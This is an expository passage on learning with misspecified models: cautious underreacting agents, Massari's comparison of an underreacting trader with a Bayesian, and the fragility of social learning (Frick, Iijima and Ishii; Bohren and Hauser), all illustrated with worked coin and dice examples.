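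To see why small steps help, suppose Ana is almost certain of 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, a head multiplies her small belief in 0.8 by 1.6, and a tail multiplies it by 0.4. The average factor is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.12, a rise of 12%. But the logarithm of her belief falls by 0.085 on average, so the belief goes to zero. If γ = 0.1, the factors are 1.06 and 0.94, and the logarithm rises by 0.010 on average. For small steps, the logarithm of a factor is almost equal to the change itself, so the average rise outweighs the effect of volatility. With small steps, Ana therefore moves away from certainty of 0.5. She moves away from certainty of 0.8 for the same reason, and her belief settles where her forecast is right.

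The general theorem covers any finite set of candidates and signals, as long as the agent starts with a positive belief in every candidate and considers every signal possible under each. Her forecast then converges with probability 1 to the mixture of candidates with the lowest relative entropy from the truth. This mixture is always at least as close to the truth as the best single candidate, which is where the Bayesian's forecast converges. Both forecasts converge to the truth if the model is correct. In the coin example, both settle on 0.8 if the true probability of heads is 0.9, because no mixture of 0.5 and 0.8 comes closer.

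Mixtures can also correct wrong assumptions about how variables are related. Suppose diet affects sleep and both affect health, but an agent assumes that diet and sleep are independent, so every distribution she considers is wrong. A mixture of these distributions can still reproduce the correlation between diet and sleep, so the cautious agent can come to predict all three variables correctly.

A cautious agent can forecast signals better than a Bayesian and still hold a less accurate belief about the state. Caution limits the damage from a badly wrong model, but it can also prevent certainty when the model is close enough to right for a Bayesian to learn the truth. Suppose a signal is "high" with probability 2/3 in the true state, but the agent thinks that this probability is 1/10 there and 9/10 in the false state. A Bayesian becomes certain of the false state, while the cautious agent's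 belief in the truth settles at 7/24, because at that belief she predicts "high" with the correct probability. Now suppose the agent only exaggerates, assigning "high" a probability of 9/10 in the true state and 1/10 in the false one. The Bayesian then learns the truth, while the cautious agent's belief in it settles at 17/24.

This protection requires underreaction in probabilities. If Ana instead raises each likelihood ratio to a power below 1, her log-odds of 0.5 against 0.8 grow more slowly than a Bayesian's but still without limit, so she becomes certain of the same wrong candidate.

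The cautious agent can react more strongly to some signals than to others and still forecast better than a Bayesian. Suppose signal a has a true probability of 2/3, and the two candidate values are 3/4 and 1/4. A Bayesian settles on 3/4. If the cautious agent's steps are always a third larger after a than after the other signal, her forecast settles at 8/11, or 0.727, which is closer to the truth. If they are three times as large, she also settles on 3/4. If she instead reacts three times as strongly to whichever signal confirms her current view, her belief in 3/4 may settle near 0.3 or near 1, depending on chance early on.

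### Caution in a market

An agent can forecast better than a Bayesian even if her steps stay the same size, although her belief then keeps moving. *Under-reaction* (Massari, 2025) compares a Bayesian trader with one who underreacts by a constant amount. The two have the same information, candidate models and patience, and they trade in a market where they can bet on every possible sequence of events.

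The underreacting trader never loses everything to the Bayesian, whatever process generates the data, because there is a limit to how much worse her forecasts can be. The probability she gives to any sequence of events is at least p^(1/γ) times the Bayesian's, where p is the smallest prior on any candidate. With two equally likely candidates and γ = 0.2, that multiplier is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. If both traders have logarithmic utility, her consumption relative to the Bayesian's therefore never falls below 1/32 of its starting value.

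The Bayesian, however, can lose everything. In Massari's example, an event occurs with probability 0.5, and the candidates are 0.4 and 0.7. The Bayesian settles on 0.4. The other trader has γ = 0.2, and her forecast keeps changing but is between 0.4 and 0.6 most of the time, so she forecasts better on average and eventually takes all the wealth. For this to happen, some mixture of the candidates must be more accurate than either one alone, and γ must be small enough, here below 2/3, to keep her from settling on one of them. For Ana's coin with candidates 0.5 and 0.8, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.65.

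A Bayesian could match these forecasts by adding every mixture to her list of candidates, and *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* describes its cautious agent as behaving in the long run like a Bayesian with the longer list. But underreaction hedges against a wrong list without requiring a better one. Massari argues that a Bayesian who is certain that one of her candidates is true has no reason to lengthen the list. The longer list also slows her learning, so if one of the original candidates is true, she loses everything to the underreacting trader who kept the short list.

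### Small mistakes about other people

A lone agent who keeps receiving signals settles on the candidate that best fits what she sees, so a small error in her likelihoods usually leads to a small error in her final belief. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) show in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* that this does not hold when people learn mainly from one another.

In their model, the state is a number on a continuous scale, such as the quality of a product. Each person in a very large population receives one private signal about it. In every later period she meets someone at random and sees which of two actions that person takes, such as buying or not buying. Actions depend on people's tastes as well as their beliefs. If everyone knows how tastes vary in the population, they all learn the true quality. But for any quality level, there is an arbitrarily small error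 about the distribution of tastes that makes almost everyone certain of that level, whatever the true quality is.

A simplified version, in which everyone sees the share of buyers in each period, shows how this happens. Suppose that when everyone believes the quality is q, on a scale from 0 to 1, the share who buy is 0.5 + 0.4(q − 0.5). People slightly underestimate how much tastes differ, so they think the share is 0.5 + 0.404(q − 0.5). This error is at most 0.2 percentage points.

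Suppose the true quality is 0.9 and everyone starts out believing this. People expect 66.16% to buy, but only 66% do. They explain the shortfall by lowering their estimate of the quality to 0.896. Slightly fewer people then buy, so they lower their estimate again. Each round shrinks the gap between the estimate and 0.5 by about 1%. After 100 rounds the estimate is 0.65, and after 500 it is 0.503. If the true quality were 0.1, the estimate would rise to 0.5 in the same way.

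The true quality affects people's first estimates but doesn't directly affect what they see later, because purchases depend only on beliefs and tastes. Beliefs can therefore stop changing only where the expected and actual shares agree, which in this example happens only at 0.5. At that point people see exactly what they expect, so they have no evidence of their mistake. If the two shares agree at several quality levels, beliefs settle on one of those levels or on an end of the scale, and a range of true qualities leads to the same final belief.

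New private signals in every period reduce this fragility. People's final beliefs again depend on the true state, and a small enough error does little harm. But Frick and colleagues show that if those signals are weak enough, very small errors about tastes can still bring everyone close to the same false belief. The continuing signals in the network models therefore give agents some protection, but how much depends on how strong the signals are relative to the error.

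Errors are also less likely to prevent learning when there are fewer possible states. For any finite number of states, errors below some size are harmless, but that size shrinks to zero as the states become more finely spaced. Frick and colleagues therefore suggest that a central bank or consumer agency might do better by releasing only vague information, because a group is less likely to get a simpler question wrong.

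Bohren and Hauser reach a more reassuring conclusion for people who act one after another and want to know which of two states is true. They assume that some people always follow their own signals alone, so some actions remain informative however confident everyone else becomes. If everyone's model of the signals and of other people is close enough to correct, they all learn the truth. Larger errors can make everyone certain of the false state or keep beliefs fluctuating forever. People with different models can also become certain of opposite states after seeing the same actions.

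In one of their examples, partisans slant every signal towards one state. If a signal should move someone from even odds to a belief s in that state, it moves a partisan to s^ν, where ν is below 1. With ν = 0.4, a signal that justifies a belief of 0.25 produces a belief of 0.57. The other people read their signals correctly but do not know that partisans exist. If 80% of people are non-partisan and one person in ten follows only her own signals, everyone else learns the truth however strong the slant. If only half are non-partisan, learning is guaranteed only for ν above 0.4. When learning fails, it fails for non-partisans too, because they interpret the partisans' actions as if they were based on correctly read signals.

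### Repairing the martingale argument

With a correct model, the odds of a false state to the true one are a martingale, which guarantees that they converge. A wrong model removes this guarantee. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, Ana's odds that the probability of heads is 0.8 rather than 0.5 rise by 12% per toss on average, although they tend to zero.

Taking the fourth root of the odds solves the problem in this case. The root is multiplied by 1.125 after a head and by 0.795 after a tail, an average factor of 0.993, so it is a supermartingale. Because it is also positive, it converges, and so do the odds. When one candidate is closer to the truth than another in relative entropy, raising the odds to some small enough power always gives a supermartingale. For a small power, the average proportional change is roughly the power times the average change in log-odds, which is negative.

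Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, restore part of the martingale argument for a wide range of wrong models, including models of social learning. They introduce a ranking of an agent's candidate models by predictive accuracy. In a group, what people observe depends on what they currently believe, so the ranking of two models may change as beliefs change. The paper therefore gives one set of conditions for beliefs to converge to a limit from some starting points, and another for them to converge to it from all starting points.

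Their method also applies when learning keeps slowing down, as when people must pay for information or see only what earlier people did. *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* shows that vanishingly small errors can then cause extreme failures, even if agents with a correct model would learn the truth. This is consistent with Bohren and Hauser's result, which requires some actions to remain informative. If actions reveal less and less as people become more confident, even a tiny error in reading them can eventually outweigh what they reveal.

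### Likelihoods learned from a few trials

An agent may also know that her model is unreliable because she has had little chance to test it. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models* illustrates this with dice. Each agent can roll several labelled dice a limited number of times, then receives an unlabelled die and has to work out which labelled die it matches. Her likelihoods are only estimates, and she may have tested some dice much more than others.

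The proposed rule gives each hypothesis a score that starts at 1. After each new signal, an agent takes a weighted geometric mean of her own and her neighbours' scores and multiplies it by a ratio of two predicted probabilities of that signal. The numerator is based on the labelled trials and the new signals so far, and the denominator on the new signals alone. The scores are not probabilities, because hypotheses with different amounts of testing are hard to compare directly. A score above 1 means that the labelled trials for that hypothesis fit the new signals, and a hypothesis that nobody has tested stays at 1.

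Suppose Ana has tossed a coin of kind A ten times and seen seven heads, and one of kind B ten times and seen three. She then tosses an unlabelled coin, which is of kind A and lands heads 70% of the time. For each prediction, she adds one to the number of heads and two to the number of tosses. Before the first new toss, she predicts heads with probability 8/12 using her labelled trials for A and 1/2 without them, so a head multiplies A's score by 1.33. As she keeps tossing, both predictions approach the frequency of heads in the new tosses, so their ratio tends to 1 and her scores settle at 2.9 for A and 0.10 for B.

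More tosses of the unlabelled coin cannot make up for having too few labelled tosses. With a hundred labelled tosses of each kind, in the same proportions, B's score would settle at about two in a hundred trillion. As the number of labelled tosses grows without limit, the score tends to zero for any hypothesis that some agent's signals can distinguish from the truth, as in the usual learning results.

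In a connected network where links run both ways and everyone has equal influence, all agents' scores converge to the geometric mean of the scores they would have reached alone. If Ben has never tossed a labelled coin, his scores would stay at 1 without Ana. When he and Ana share scores, both settle at 1.7 for A and 0.31 for B. Ben gains from Ana's trials, but his lack of trials brings her scores closer to 1.
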